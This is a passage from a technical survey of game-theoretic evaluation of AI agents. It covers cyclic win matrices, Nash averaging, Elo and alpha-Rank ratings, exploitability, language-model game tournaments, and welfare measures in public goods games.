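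C gets the most weight, even though it is joint last on average, because the mix has to leave an opponent with no profitable choice. An opponent who fields A gains 0.3 against B and loses 0.1 against C, so the mix needs three times as much C as B to stop A from profiting. An opponent who fields B loses 0.3 to A and gains 0.2 against C, so the mix needs two parts of A for every three of C. These two ratios give A, B and C in the proportions 2 : 1 : 3.

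C's weight is therefore the share of C needed to stop A from beating the equilibrium mix, and doesn't measure C's strength. If C beat A 70% of the time instead of 60%, its weight would fall from 0.50 to 0.43, because less C would be enough. Nash averaging rates agents by scoring them against this mix.

The same idea gives a way to compare two groups, P and Q. Each side fields its members with the probabilities pᵢ and qⱼ that are in equilibrium for a match between the two groups. The relative population performance is the resulting average score:

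v(P, Q) = Σ pᵢ qⱼ φ(i, j)

If P contains only A, and Q contains B and C, then Q always plays C and the result is −0.1. A loses even though it has the top rating and B and C tie for last. B alone would score −0.3 against A and C, and C alone would score −0.2 against A and B. When the agents form a true ladder, the measure compares the best member of each group.

Adding a member never lowers a group's score on this measure, because the group can always leave that member out. A good score is therefore not evidence of emergent behaviour. Five different models can outperform any one of them without communicating, purely because someone can choose which one plays.

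Effective diversity measures how far the useful members of a single group beat one another:

d(P) = Σ pᵢ pⱼ max(φ(i, j), 0)

The weights p come from the equilibrium within the group, and only wins count. A's wins over B contribute 1/3 × 1/6 × 0.3, or 1/60. The other two winning matches contribute the same, for a total of 0.05. Perfect rock-paper-scissors, where every match has a certain winner, scores 0.167, so the cycle in the example is fairly mild. If A beat C, it would beat everyone and get all the weight, and effective diversity would be zero. Balduzzi and colleagues chose this deliberately because they didn't want to reward agents for finding new ways to lose.

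Expected cardinality, a later measure from research on training populations, is roughly the number of agents in a random selection that favours agents with dissimilar results. Its formula is Σ λ/(1 + λ), where the λs are the eigenvalues of the evaluation matrix multiplied by its transpose. In the example these are 0.14, 0.14 and 0, so expected cardinality is about 0.25. If one result is reversed so that A beats C 60% of the time, the cycle disappears and effective diversity drops to zero, but expected cardinality is still 0.25. This is because expected cardinality reflects differences in the agents' results, whether or not the weaker agents are useful. It therefore suits a claim that a group contains varied players, but effective diversity is a better fit for a claim that no player dominates.

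### Experiments with Blotto and Lotto

Balduzzi and colleagues tested these ideas on learning programs in two games with many cycles. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Splitting the coins 5, 5, 0 loses to 6, 0, 4, which loses to 4, 1, 5, which loses to 5, 5, 0. In Differentiable Lotto, players place servers on a map to attract nine customers. The payoff changes smoothly as a server moves, so the programs can learn by gradient ascent.

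They compared four ways of choosing opponents for a new agent to train against:

- its own latest version, as in self-play
- an equal mix of all the agents so far
- the Nash mix of the agents so far
- the "rectified" Nash mix, which contains only opponents that the agent already beats or ties with

The rectified method trains agents against the opponents they beat and ignores their weaknesses. In the A, B, C example, it would train A against B, B against C, and C against A. This pushes the agents further apart, whereas training them against opponents they lose to shrinks the differences between them. For example, a rock agent trained against paper becomes more like scissors.

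In both games, the population from the rectified method beat those from the other three methods when all had the same training budget, and this held over a wide range of budgets. The equal mix and the ordinary Nash mix did about equally well, and self-play did worst. In Lotto, only the rectified method enlarged the gamescape at every step.

The rectified method directly optimises effective diversity, so comparing the methods on that measure would have been circular. Relative population performance was a fairer test. However, self-play did worse partly because it produces one final agent, while the other methods produce a population. When the researchers kept every agent self-play produced during training, it still came last in Lotto, though by a smaller margin, but in Blotto it slightly beat both the equal mix and the ordinary Nash mix. They also warn that the rectified method can fill a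 population with narrow specialists that each exploit only one opponent. Such a population would look diverse but would not perform well against new opponents.

### Where cycles occur

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that in games people enjoy playing, cycles are most common at middling levels of skill. They picture a spinning top whose height is skill and whose width is the amount of cycling. In the middle, many styles of play are about equally good and counter one another. There is less variety at the highest skill levels, where skill decides most games, and at the lowest, because very few strategies are bad enough to lose to everything.

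Nash clustering measures strength and cycling separately. It finds the Nash equilibrium over all the agents, puts those with positive weight in the first cluster, removes them, and repeats this with the rest. The order of the clusters indicates skill, and their sizes indicate how much cycling there is at each level. For example, if agent A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the three form one cluster. An agent that loses to all of them forms a second cluster by itself.

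Czarnecki and colleagues found the spinning-top shape in nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of these games, they built about 1,000 agents each by running standard search programs with different strengths and random seeds. Blotto didn't fit because its clusters kept growing towards the top. Strong play in Blotto means mixing more and more allocations, so better players don't converge on a single style.

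The spinning-top shape depends partly on how the agents were chosen. "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" varied search strength to cover the range of skill and added programs that tried to lose so that the bottom of the top would show up. The paper acknowledges that this sampling isn't guaranteed to cover all strategies evenly. Still, Blotto and the disc game came out differently, which would be surprising if the analysis always produced a spinning top.

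They also proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, each strategy has an identity number, which the player encodes in its opening moves. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table and deliberately play to the result listed there. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through all the strategies. By the same argument, 47 tic-tac-toe strategies can be built to match any such table. The proof shows that the rules allow these patterns, but nobody plays like this, so it can't be used to predict what a tournament will look like.

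If the hypothesis holds for language-model agents, a cyclic share measured on one generation of models may not apply to the next. A group of mediocre chess players could have many cycles, and their successors could have a clear ranking from strongest to weakest because they all play better.

### Missing opponents and chance results

If only A and B had played, the matrix would have been entirely transitive, with A in front. Adding C makes it 86% cyclic. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, an agent that seems dominated could still be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed. A low cyclic share therefore describes only the agents that took part, and no finite tournament can show that the game itself has no cycles. Evaluators can reduce this problem by adding opponents that differ from those already tested, particularly ones built to beat the current leader.

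Chance can also create cycles. If three equally good agents play an odd number of games per pair, without draws, two of the eight equally likely patterns of winners are cycles, so about one such tournament in four will produce a cycle. Suppose C's 60% against A in the example came from 12 wins in 20 games. If C and A were equally matched, C would still win 12 or more about a quarter of the time, so the result that completes the cycle could easily be luck. The chance of 120 or more wins in 200 games is only about 0.3%.

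The cyclic share is even easier to misread in a large tournament. Among n identical agents that play equal numbers of games, chance alone produces an average cyclic share of (n − 2)/n, which is 33% for three agents, 80% for ten and 90% for twenty. The share rises because ratings can account for only n − 1 independent differences, while the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of n, so most of the noise in a large tournament is counted as cyclic. A 90% cyclic share among twenty models is therefore consistent with the models being indistinguishable.

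Cycle counts have a similar baseline. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes that when every pair has a winner, any longer cycle contains a three-way cycle, so three-way cycles are the natural unit to count. If results are coin tosses, a quarter of all triples are cycles on average. When agents differ in strength, chance produces far fewer. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) shows that for n agents evenly spaced in strength, the expected number of three-way cycles grows only in proportion to n, although the number of triples grows with n³. Nearly all of these cycles involve agents close in strength, so a cycle among agents with very different ratings is much more interesting than one among three that are nearly tied. *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* (2026) uses the mathematics behind the transitive–cyclic split to build a significance test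 of whether results support a ranking.

### Win matrices between language models

Published cyclic shares for contests between language models are hard to find. The main tournaments of 2025 and 2026 report loops, upsets or rankings instead, which only partly show how cyclic the contests are.

The most cyclic-looking results come from Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Who is a Better Player*, who had 20 models play five board games. Each pair met three times in each game. The researchers drew an arrow from the winner of each best-of-three match to the loser, then counted loops in the resulting graph:

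| Game | Players in the longest loop | Number of loops |
|---|---|---|
| Free-style (players first agree on the rules) | 19 | 93 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 19 | 79 |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | 17 | 93 |
| Reversi | 17 | 79 |
| Chess | 6 | 8 |

If coin tosses decided every pairing among twenty players, they would form 285 three-player loops on average, and there would almost always be a loop through all twenty. Long loops are therefore weak evidence of real strategic cycles, although Zhou and colleagues take the loops as a sign that the models' skill is unstable and depends on the opponent. Most of the chess games were draws, which produce no arrows, so the low figure for chess doesn't show that chess is more orderly.

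The published win totals set an upper limit on the cyclic share. In Gomoku, the models' average number of wins ranged from 1 to 17 out of 19. By the shortcut from the averages, ratings account for about 22.8 of the matrix's sum of squares. That sum can be at most 47.5, which would require one side to win every game in each of the 190 pairs. The cyclic share in Gomoku is therefore no more than about 52%, well below the 90% expected from identical players, so some models really were better at Gomoku than others. For tic-tac-toe, the same calculation gives a weaker limit of about 84%. With three games per pair, an unknown part of what is left is due to chance.

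In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) show how cycles can disappear with more data. They had eight models play 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which a hidden minority tries to deceive the other players. They drew an arrow from one model to another if the first more often had the better result in games that included both. The full graph had no cycles, but graphs built from random samples of 1,000 of these games had about two on average. A smaller study of the same models could therefore easily have reported a strategic cycle that wasn't there. As with X, Y and Z, the absence of cycles in the full graph doesn't show how large the cyclic part is.

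Their poker results are less tidy, even with 20,000 hands per pair of models. GPT-5 mini lost far more chips than any other model, but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. These wins would be part of a cycle if either Gemini model usually beat one of the seven models that beat GPT-5 mini. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, but it came third in chips because it won heavily against weak ones. A matrix of match wins would therefore rank these models differently from a matrix of chips, and the two could have different cyclic shares. Researchers should choose between them before looking at the results.

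The best evidence that language models mostly form a ladder comes from two-player betting games. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, generated 50 new zero-sum card games and collected more than 40,000 matches among 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They gave each model a strength α and fitted

margin = αᵢ − αⱼ + error

to the difference in chips, which is the transitive model from earlier with chips in place of win rates. Of the 47 pairs of models that met, 41 had average margins in the direction that the ratings predict. None of the six exceptions was statistically significant.

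This count reflects only who came out ahead, though, and the margins average over all the games, so a cycle in one card game could cancel an opposite cycle in another. Shadarevian and colleagues found that models' strengths varied from game to game. After correcting for noise, that variation was about a third as large as the variation in overall strength, or about two-thirds without the weakest model, though the second figure is very uncertain. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* likewise gives each model several skills instead of one when it analyses about 38,000 matches across 30 text games. Both results concern differences between games, and a model can be good at poker and bad at chess without a cycle in either.

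The split would be more informative in games where cycles are likely. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) had six models play rock-paper-scissors against themselves and each other, with 50 rounds per pairing and three repeats, so its records could fill an evaluation matrix. *Not Yet* (2026) collected 207 Blotto strategies from language models and ranked the models by average points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out on top, but in a game like Blotto the ranking depends heavily on which strategies are in the pool. Some models also contributed more strategies than planned because the organisers had to replace invalid entries, and this can shift the averages just as a second copy of C did.

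Cycles in other comparisons of language models can have nothing to do with strategy. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) looks at cycles in a judge model's preferences between answers, which may come from the judge's own inconsistency. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds widespread cycles among models that never play each other, when several measures of accuracy and efficiency are treated as votes on which model is better.

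None of these tools can measure cooperation. In the folder game, both agents always get the same payoff. The only way to fit these results into an antisymmetric matrix is to subtract one agent's payoff from the other's, which gives zero for every pair. A team that always completes the handover would therefore have the same matrix as a team that never does.

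## Rating agents and finding how far they can be exploited

Many leaderboards for language models give each model a single Elo rating. In the Elo model, the probability that agent i beats agent j depends only on the gap between their ratings, rᵢ and rⱼ:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

An agent with a 100-point rating lead is expected to win 64% of games, rising to 76% at 200 points and 91% at 400. After each game the loser gives points to the winner, and an upset moves more points than an expected result. At a common setting, a favourite with a 200-point lead gains about 8 points by winning and loses about 24 by losing.

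The model assumes that the agents can be ranked in a single order from weakest to strongest. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) showed that the ratings stop changing when each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair of agents plays equally often, the ratings therefore depend only on each agent's total number of wins, not on which agents it beat.

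In the earlier example, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. If each agent plays each opponent once, A wins 1.2 games on average, and B and C win 0.9 each. Elo therefore gives B and C the same rating and A a rating 70 points higher. These ratings predict that A beats C 60% of the time, but A actually beats C 40% of the time.

Real Go programs have also formed a cycle. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat one with a policy network in 70% of games, the policy version always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues predicted all three favourites correctly by giving each program two extra numbers that describe its place in the cycle.

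### How copies change a rating

Suppose three copies of C enter the tournament instead of one. A's average score falls to (0.3 − 3 × 0.1)/5 = 0, and B's rises to (−0.3 + 3 × 0.2)/5 = 0.06. On the Elo scale, A's 70-point lead over B becomes a 42-point deficit. B hasn't improved, but it now meets more opponents it can beat.

This can happen without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. With one copy of each agent, Elo predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time, which is too low. With ten copies of B, the prediction drops to about 63%, because the many close games against B outweigh the lopsided games between A and C.

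Current leaderboards contain plenty of near-copies. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), published in November, rates 39 models at chess on Game Arena, a platform where language models play each other. The weakest model is fixed at zero, so these numbers are not comparable with human chess ratings:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Cost per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,648 | 1,608–1,687 | 16.0¢ |
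| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,459 | 1,422–1,496 | 4.2¢ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,437 | 1,400–1,467 | 30.7¢ |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,372 | 1,334–1,406 | 2.7¢ |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,315 | 1,275–1,352 | 7.3¢ |

Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra corresponds to scoring about 77% against it. However, six of the top ten models are versions of Gemini. If they share a weakness that a rival exploits, or a strength it struggles against, that one matchup counts six times in the rival's rating. The intervals don't account for this, because they come from resampling the results of the models that took part. Playing every pair over a hundred times, as Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised when Game Arena launched, doesn't fix it either.

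The choice of games raises a similar problem. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that rankings differ from game to game, and they plan to combine all the games into one rating. Adding several games that test the same skill would tilt that rating toward the skill unless the method corrects for the overlap.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' 2018 remedy is Nash averaging, which scores each agent against the equilibrium mix from the previous section: 1/3 A, 1/6 B and 1/2 C. With three copies of C, the copies share the same half, so each gets 1/6. All three agents score exactly zero against the mix in both cases, so they tie, which seems fair for a group where each has a match it usually wins and one it usually loses. (The original method uses log-odds instead of win rates, which moves the weights slightly, to 32%, 15% and 53%, but leaves the tie.)

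If several equilibria exist, the method takes the one that spreads the weight most evenly, so the result is unique. When the agents can be ranked so that each one beats all those below it, the best agent gets all the weight, and the method rates every agent by its results against that one. The method takes little compute, but its guarantees hold only for two-player zero-sum games.

A small change in results can also make the ratings jump. If C beat A 51% of the time, all three agents would still tie at zero. At 49%, A would beat both others and take all the weight. B would drop from joint first to a distant last, at −0.3, because it does so badly against A, even though none of B's own results changed. A few dozen games are too few to distinguish 51% from 49%, so anyone who publishes Nash averages should recompute them on resampled results.

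Nash averaging can also rate agents on tasks, by having one player pick an agent and the other pick the task that is hardest for it. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to published scores for 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. The human baseline tied for first, and they concluded that AI had not yet surpassed humans on Atari as a whole and that the set of games favoured the programs. But the method gives every agent with positive weight the same top rating, and a few games that suit humans may be enough to put the human baseline in that group.

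Lanctot and colleagues object that the method needs comparable scores across tasks, can discard most of the tasks, and is very sensitive to which agents take part. They prefer to treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents. The rule they favour, maximal lotteries, solves the same kind of game but uses the margin of votes between each pair of agents as the payoff. It is robust to copies of agents, and evaluators can still count a task more heavily by giving it more votes.

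### Alpha-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, replaced the equilibrium with a model of evolution. Imagine a population of m players who all use the same agent. One of them switches to a different agent at random, and the others then tend to copy whoever is doing better. Eventually the newcomer either takes over or disappears. Its chance of taking over is

ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

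Here Δ is the newcomer's payoff minus the existing agent's when the two meet, and α sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. If Δ is zero, the chance is 1/m. Repeating this process gives a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, in which each state is a population using one agent. An agent's score is the long-run share of time the population spends using it.

With win rates as payoffs, 50 players and α = 1, the population in the example spends 51% of its time on A, 28% on C and 21% on B. A lasts longest because C, the only agent that can displace it, has only a small advantage over it. As α grows, even a small advantage almost guarantees a takeover, and each share approaches one third. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing.

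The ranking always exists, is unique and extends to games with more than two players, where finding a Nash equilibrium can be intractable. But adding copies of an agent can change it. With three copies of C and a large α, random switches away from A land on a copy of C three times as often as on B. The population therefore leaves A sooner and ends up spending 3/7 of its time on B and 1/7 on each of the other four agents. B goes from a three-way tie to a clear lead, as it did with plain averages.

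At large α only the winner of each pairing matters, so a single mistaken result can also have a big effect. If a short match wrongly put A ahead of C, A's share would rise from one third to nearly 100%. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) studies alpha-Rank with incomplete match data because of problems like this.

The work required depends on the number of combinations of agents. Six players with four options each have 4,096 combinations. Each combination needs measured payoffs, and the standard calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of combinations. Two-player contests are much easier. For chess, Omidshafiei and colleagues ranked 56 snapshots of the program AlphaZero from different stages of training. The final snapshot came first with a score of 0.39, but one from 86% of the way through training came fifth, ahead of several later ones.

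### Equilibrium ratings for language models

On chat leaderboards, users submit a prompt and compare two models' answers, so the choice of prompts can distort the ratings as much as the choice of opponents. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) treats evaluation as a game in which a "king" and a "rebel" each choose a model and a third player chooses a prompt. The king and rebel each try to choose the model with the better answer, while the prompt player scores higher when the two answers differ more in quality. The rebel incurs a penalty for choosing the same model as the king. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching from the equilibrium strategy to that model.

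Games like this can have many equilibria, and copying an option may change which one the usual methods choose. Liu and colleagues therefore chose an equilibrium using a version of entropy that counts identical options as one. They tested the method on 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro judging the answers. At first, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies, the model's Elo rank had fallen sharply, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500.

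Gemini 1.5 Pro came first in a ranking it judged, which is a reason to distrust the order, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the two methods, because both used the same judgements. The guarantee covers only exact copies, although ranks changed gradually when the copies were merely similar. The method also needs many judgements, with eight for each of 136 pairs on each of 500 prompts, or 544,000 in total.

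It is less clear that repeated prompts should count only once. Repetition shows what users need when hundreds of people independently ask for help with the same spreadsheet problem, but not when one person submits it hundreds of times to move a rating. An equilibrium rating treats both cases alike, which helps it resist manipulation but makes it less useful for predicting how satisfied typical users will be.

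*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to choose an equilibrium. It uses coarse correlated equilibria, which are lotteries over complete combinations of choices where no player would gain by abandoning the lottery for one fixed choice. In the folder game from the first section, the lottery could be a shared coin flip that sends both agents to A or both to B. They always match and get 1. An agent that ignored the coin and always picked A would average 0.5, so its gain from deviating is −0.5.

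The algorithm searches for the lottery that minimises the largest gain from deviating. It fixes the ratings of the options that reach this limit, then repeats the search for the rest. Each step is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently. Every finite game has exactly one set of these ratings. Adding copies of an option doesn't change them, and no option is rated below one that it matches or beats in every situation. In two-player zero-sum games the ratings match Nash averaging up to a constant, so A, B and C tie again.

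Marris and colleagues applied this method to August 2024 data from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first, because each was strong on tasks where the others were weaker. Elo and plain averages had given them different ranks. The tie probably describes the data better, but anyone choosing a single model still has to decide which tasks matter. The method requires a result for every model on every task, which is why they used LiveBench instead of Chatbot Arena, where each prompt usually goes to only two models.

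### Exploitability and NashConv

A rating measures how an agent does against a pool of opponents, while exploitability measures how it does against the opponent that scores highest against it. In the pool of A, B and C, the highest average score any opponent gets is 0.1 against A, 0.3 against B and 0.2 against C. Adding copies of these agents doesn't change these figures, but a new opponent could raise them, so they are only lower bounds on exploitability.

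In rock-paper-scissors, it is possible to check every reply. Against the 50–25–25 agent from the first section, which favours rock, the opponent's average profits are:

| Opponent always plays | Profit per game |
|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 × 0 − 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0 |
| Paper | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |
| Scissors | −0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25 |

Paper is the best response, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25. NashConv adds up what every player could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay put:

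NashConv = Σ (best-response payoff of player i − current payoff of player i)

If two copies of this agent play each other, each could gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 0.5. Some papers report this total, and others, such as *StratFormer* (2026), halve it to get a per-player figure. Comparing numbers from different papers without checking which figure each reports can make one agent look twice as exploitable as another.

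Exploitability accounts for any advantage built into a game by measuring how far a player's worst-case average falls below what the safest strategy guarantees. For example, in a game where two players each show heads or tails, the matcher wins 2 if both show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and otherwise loses 1. The matcher's safest strategy is to show heads 40% of the time, which guarantees an average of 0.2. If the matcher tosses a fair coin instead, the opponent can reduce that average to 0, so even uniformly random play has an exploitability of 0.2. If the matcher always shows heads, the opponent can reduce the average to −1, for an exploitability of 1.2.

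A player with low exploitability doesn't necessarily win the most, either. Picking rock, paper and scissors equally often has zero exploitability but only breaks even against the 50–25–25 agent. Always playing paper earns an average of 0.25 per game against that agent but loses every game to a player who always picks scissors. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains poker programs to exploit weak opponents, reports their winnings as a share of what a best response would win, and separately tests them against an equilibrium strategy. An evaluation needs both figures to distinguish a player that plays safe from one that takes risks to exploit weak opponents.

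### When the best response is unknown

For small games, a computer can find the exact best response by working through every possible sequence of play. Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game, has 936 distinct situations from the players' point of view. *StratFormer* computed a strategy for it with an exploitability below one millionth. To find the best response to a language-model agent this way, a researcher would have to estimate how often the agent takes each action in each situation, which would require 93,600 decisions at 100 samples per situation.

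Full-sized poker and chess are far too large for an exact calculation of exploitability. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead used search and reinforcement learning to train an opponent to beat a fixed agent. In small games, the resulting estimate approached the true exploitability. In large games, the opponent also learned to exploit strong agents, including an AlphaZero agent.

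A trained opponent's winnings give only a lower bound on how far an agent can be exploited, because no opponent can win more than the best response does. Suppose the opponent of the 50–25–25 agent is only partly trained and plays paper half the time and rock the other half. It wins 0.125 per game, half of what the best response would win. Large winnings therefore prove that the agent has a weakness, but small winnings may just mean that the training was too short, so evaluators should report the training budget with the result.

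That budget can be large for language models. At the chess prices above, 10,000 games of 40 turns would cost about $123,000 for GPT-6 Astra's moves alone and about $11,000 for Gemini 4 Argon's.

Sampling error has the opposite effect, making an agent look more exploitable than it is. A random rock-paper-scissors player will rarely have used each move equally often, so the best reply chosen after seeing the record will appear to make a profit. This apparent profit averages about 0.12 per game after 50 rounds and 0.03 after 1,000, although the true exploitability is zero. Choosing the reply using half the rounds and scoring it on the other half makes the estimate a lower bound again, on average.

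Overall move frequencies can also hide a pattern. An agent that repeats rock, paper, scissors in order uses each move a third of the time, yet an opponent who notices the pattern can then win every round. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) tested for this by having a language model play 100 games against each of ten strong rock-paper-scissors bots. The bots could see both players' past moves, but the model could not. A prompting method that helps the model randomise made it harder to exploit.

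### Equilibrium play by language models

Language models can often calculate the right mixture of choices but not play it. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), models calculated the correct probabilities for an uneven version of matching pennies, the heads-or-tails game above, but failed to follow them. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) separates calculating the probabilities from following them by also giving models a task in which the probabilities are prescribed. It cites earlier work in which models gave the equilibrium but didn't play it, or made the same choice nearly every time. A model that always picks heads is easy to beat, even if it can calculate the right probabilities.

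Playing predictably can be the right choice against a weak opponent. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that weaker models stayed predictable whatever the prompt, while prompts could make stronger ones more random. But against weak opponents, the strong models stopped randomising and exploited the opponent's patterns, as a best response would. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* changed the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors so that the equilibrium is one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. This distinguishes a model that plays the equilibrium from one that picks each move with equal probability.

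Poker tests mostly report winnings, which are noisy. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), several models each played 100 hands against Slumbot, a program that plays close to equilibrium. GPT-5 won 0.12 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) per hand, Claude 4 won 1.01, and Qwen3-1.7B, a tiny model, won 2.79. If the result of one hand has a standard deviation of 15 big blinds, which is plausible for no-limit poker, the margin of error over 100 hands is about 2.9, so none of these results would be distinguishable from breaking even. Unreadable answers were also replaced with a check or call, which happened for more than half of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's actions.

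Playing more hands would reduce the noise, but the result would still depend on the choice of opponent. An equilibrium player profits when others make plainly bad moves, such as folding an unbeatable hand, but it doesn't adapt to exploit them. In rock-paper-scissors, it would break even on average against an agent that always plays rock. An agent can therefore do well against Slumbot and still be highly exploitable.

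Lin et al. (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, tested language models against game-solving algorithms in Leduc and limit hold'em. To reduce the luck of the cards, they played 50 games and then replayed them with the seats swapped. Training a model on examples and rewarding its individual steps improved its reasoning style but did not make its play accurate. Letting it call an external solver worked much better, so a language-model agent's exploitability can depend heavily on its tools. *PokerSkill* (2026) has since reported expert-level play without training or solvers.

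Among the larger poker arenas, *Poker Arena* ran seven frontier models through 50 sessions of 1,000 hands and scored them on nine aspects of play, and Vals AI's *Poker Agent* put 17 models through 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. With more than two players, even an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee a player's payoff, because several opponents may change their play at once. Winnings at such a table rate a model only relative to the others in that group. Seating more copies of a weak player would raise the winnings of whichever model exploits it best.

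## Measuring welfare and collusion where interests partly conflict

Win matrices and exploitability suit contests in which one agent's gain is another's loss. But agents that share a computing budget, a calendar or a market can all do well or all do badly. They often face a social dilemma, a game in which the choices that benefit each player individually leave the group worse off.

In a public goods game, for example, four players each have one coin, which they can keep or put into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, including those who kept their coin. A contributed coin returns two coins to the group but only half a coin to its owner, so each player earns more by keeping their coin, whatever the others do.

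| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Total | Welfare efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 | 1 | 1 |

### Welfare, equality and sustainability

Welfare efficiency rescales the group's total payoff so that 0 is the worst attainable total and 1 the best:

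welfare efficiency = (total − worst total) / (best total − worst total)

With two contributors, it is (6 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 0.5.

The total ignores who gets what. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) therefore adds a measure of equality, which is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

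N is the number of players and Rᵢ is the total payoff of player i. With two contributors, the payoffs are 1, 1, 2 and 2. If we count each pair of players in both orders, eight pairs have payoffs that differ by 1, so equality is 1 − 8/48, or 0.83.

Equality is 1 when everyone contributes and also when nobody does, so it can't distinguish success from collapse. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) reports this problem for an AI system that shared out a common resource among simulated players. The system produced a higher surplus than three simpler allocation rules, but two of those rules had a lower Gini coefficient because the resource had collapsed under them and nobody got anything.

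Sustainability is the average time at which players collect their rewards. Over 20 rounds, a group that harvests steadily scores 10.5, and one that takes everything in the first round scores 1. But the 2017 formula counts every round with a reward equally, so a group that takes nearly everything in the first two rounds and then collects a little in every later round also scores 10.5. Weighting each round by the amount collected avoids this.

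The 2017 paper argues that no single number can track the state of a group with mixed incentives. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) takes the same view and reports all three measures. For a game about cleaning up shared waste, it also reports how much the agents cleaned.

### The price of anarchy and welfare curves

The price of anarchy is the best attainable total payoff divided by the total payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium. In a single round of the public goods game, the only equilibrium is that nobody contributes, so the price of anarchy is 8/4 = 2. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst, so it is also 2 here.

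Suppose instead that every player receives two coins if at least two of the four contribute, and nothing otherwise. As before, players who don't contribute keep their own coin. If exactly two contribute, the total is 10 and nobody gains by switching, because a contributor who withdrew would drop from 2 coins to 1. Nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, with a total of 4. The price of anarchy is therefore 2.5 and the price of stability is 1. Players here only have to agree on who contributes, whereas in the public goods game they would need a way to enforce any agreement.

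Fixed payments distort the price of anarchy. If each player in the public goods game also received ten coins for taking part, the ratio would fall from 2 to 48/44, or about 1.09, although the dilemma would be the same. Welfare efficiency would not change.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes the Schelling diagram, which plots a player's payoff from each choice against the number of others who cooperate. For the public goods game, the diagram has two parallel lines, because keeping the coin always earns a player half a coin more than contributing it. The diagram also shows the minimum viable coalition, the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than they would if everyone defected. Here it is three, since two contributors would get only one coin each, the same as if everyone kept their coin.

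A welfare curve plots the group's efficiency against the share of cooperators. In the public goods game it is a straight line, because each contributor adds one coin to the total. In the threshold game, more cooperation doesn't always mean more welfare. Efficiency is 0.14 with no contributors, falls to 0 with one, and rises to 1 with two. It then drops to 0.86 with three and 0.71 with four, because contributions beyond the second are wasted.

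### Model-written strategies in groups of up to 256

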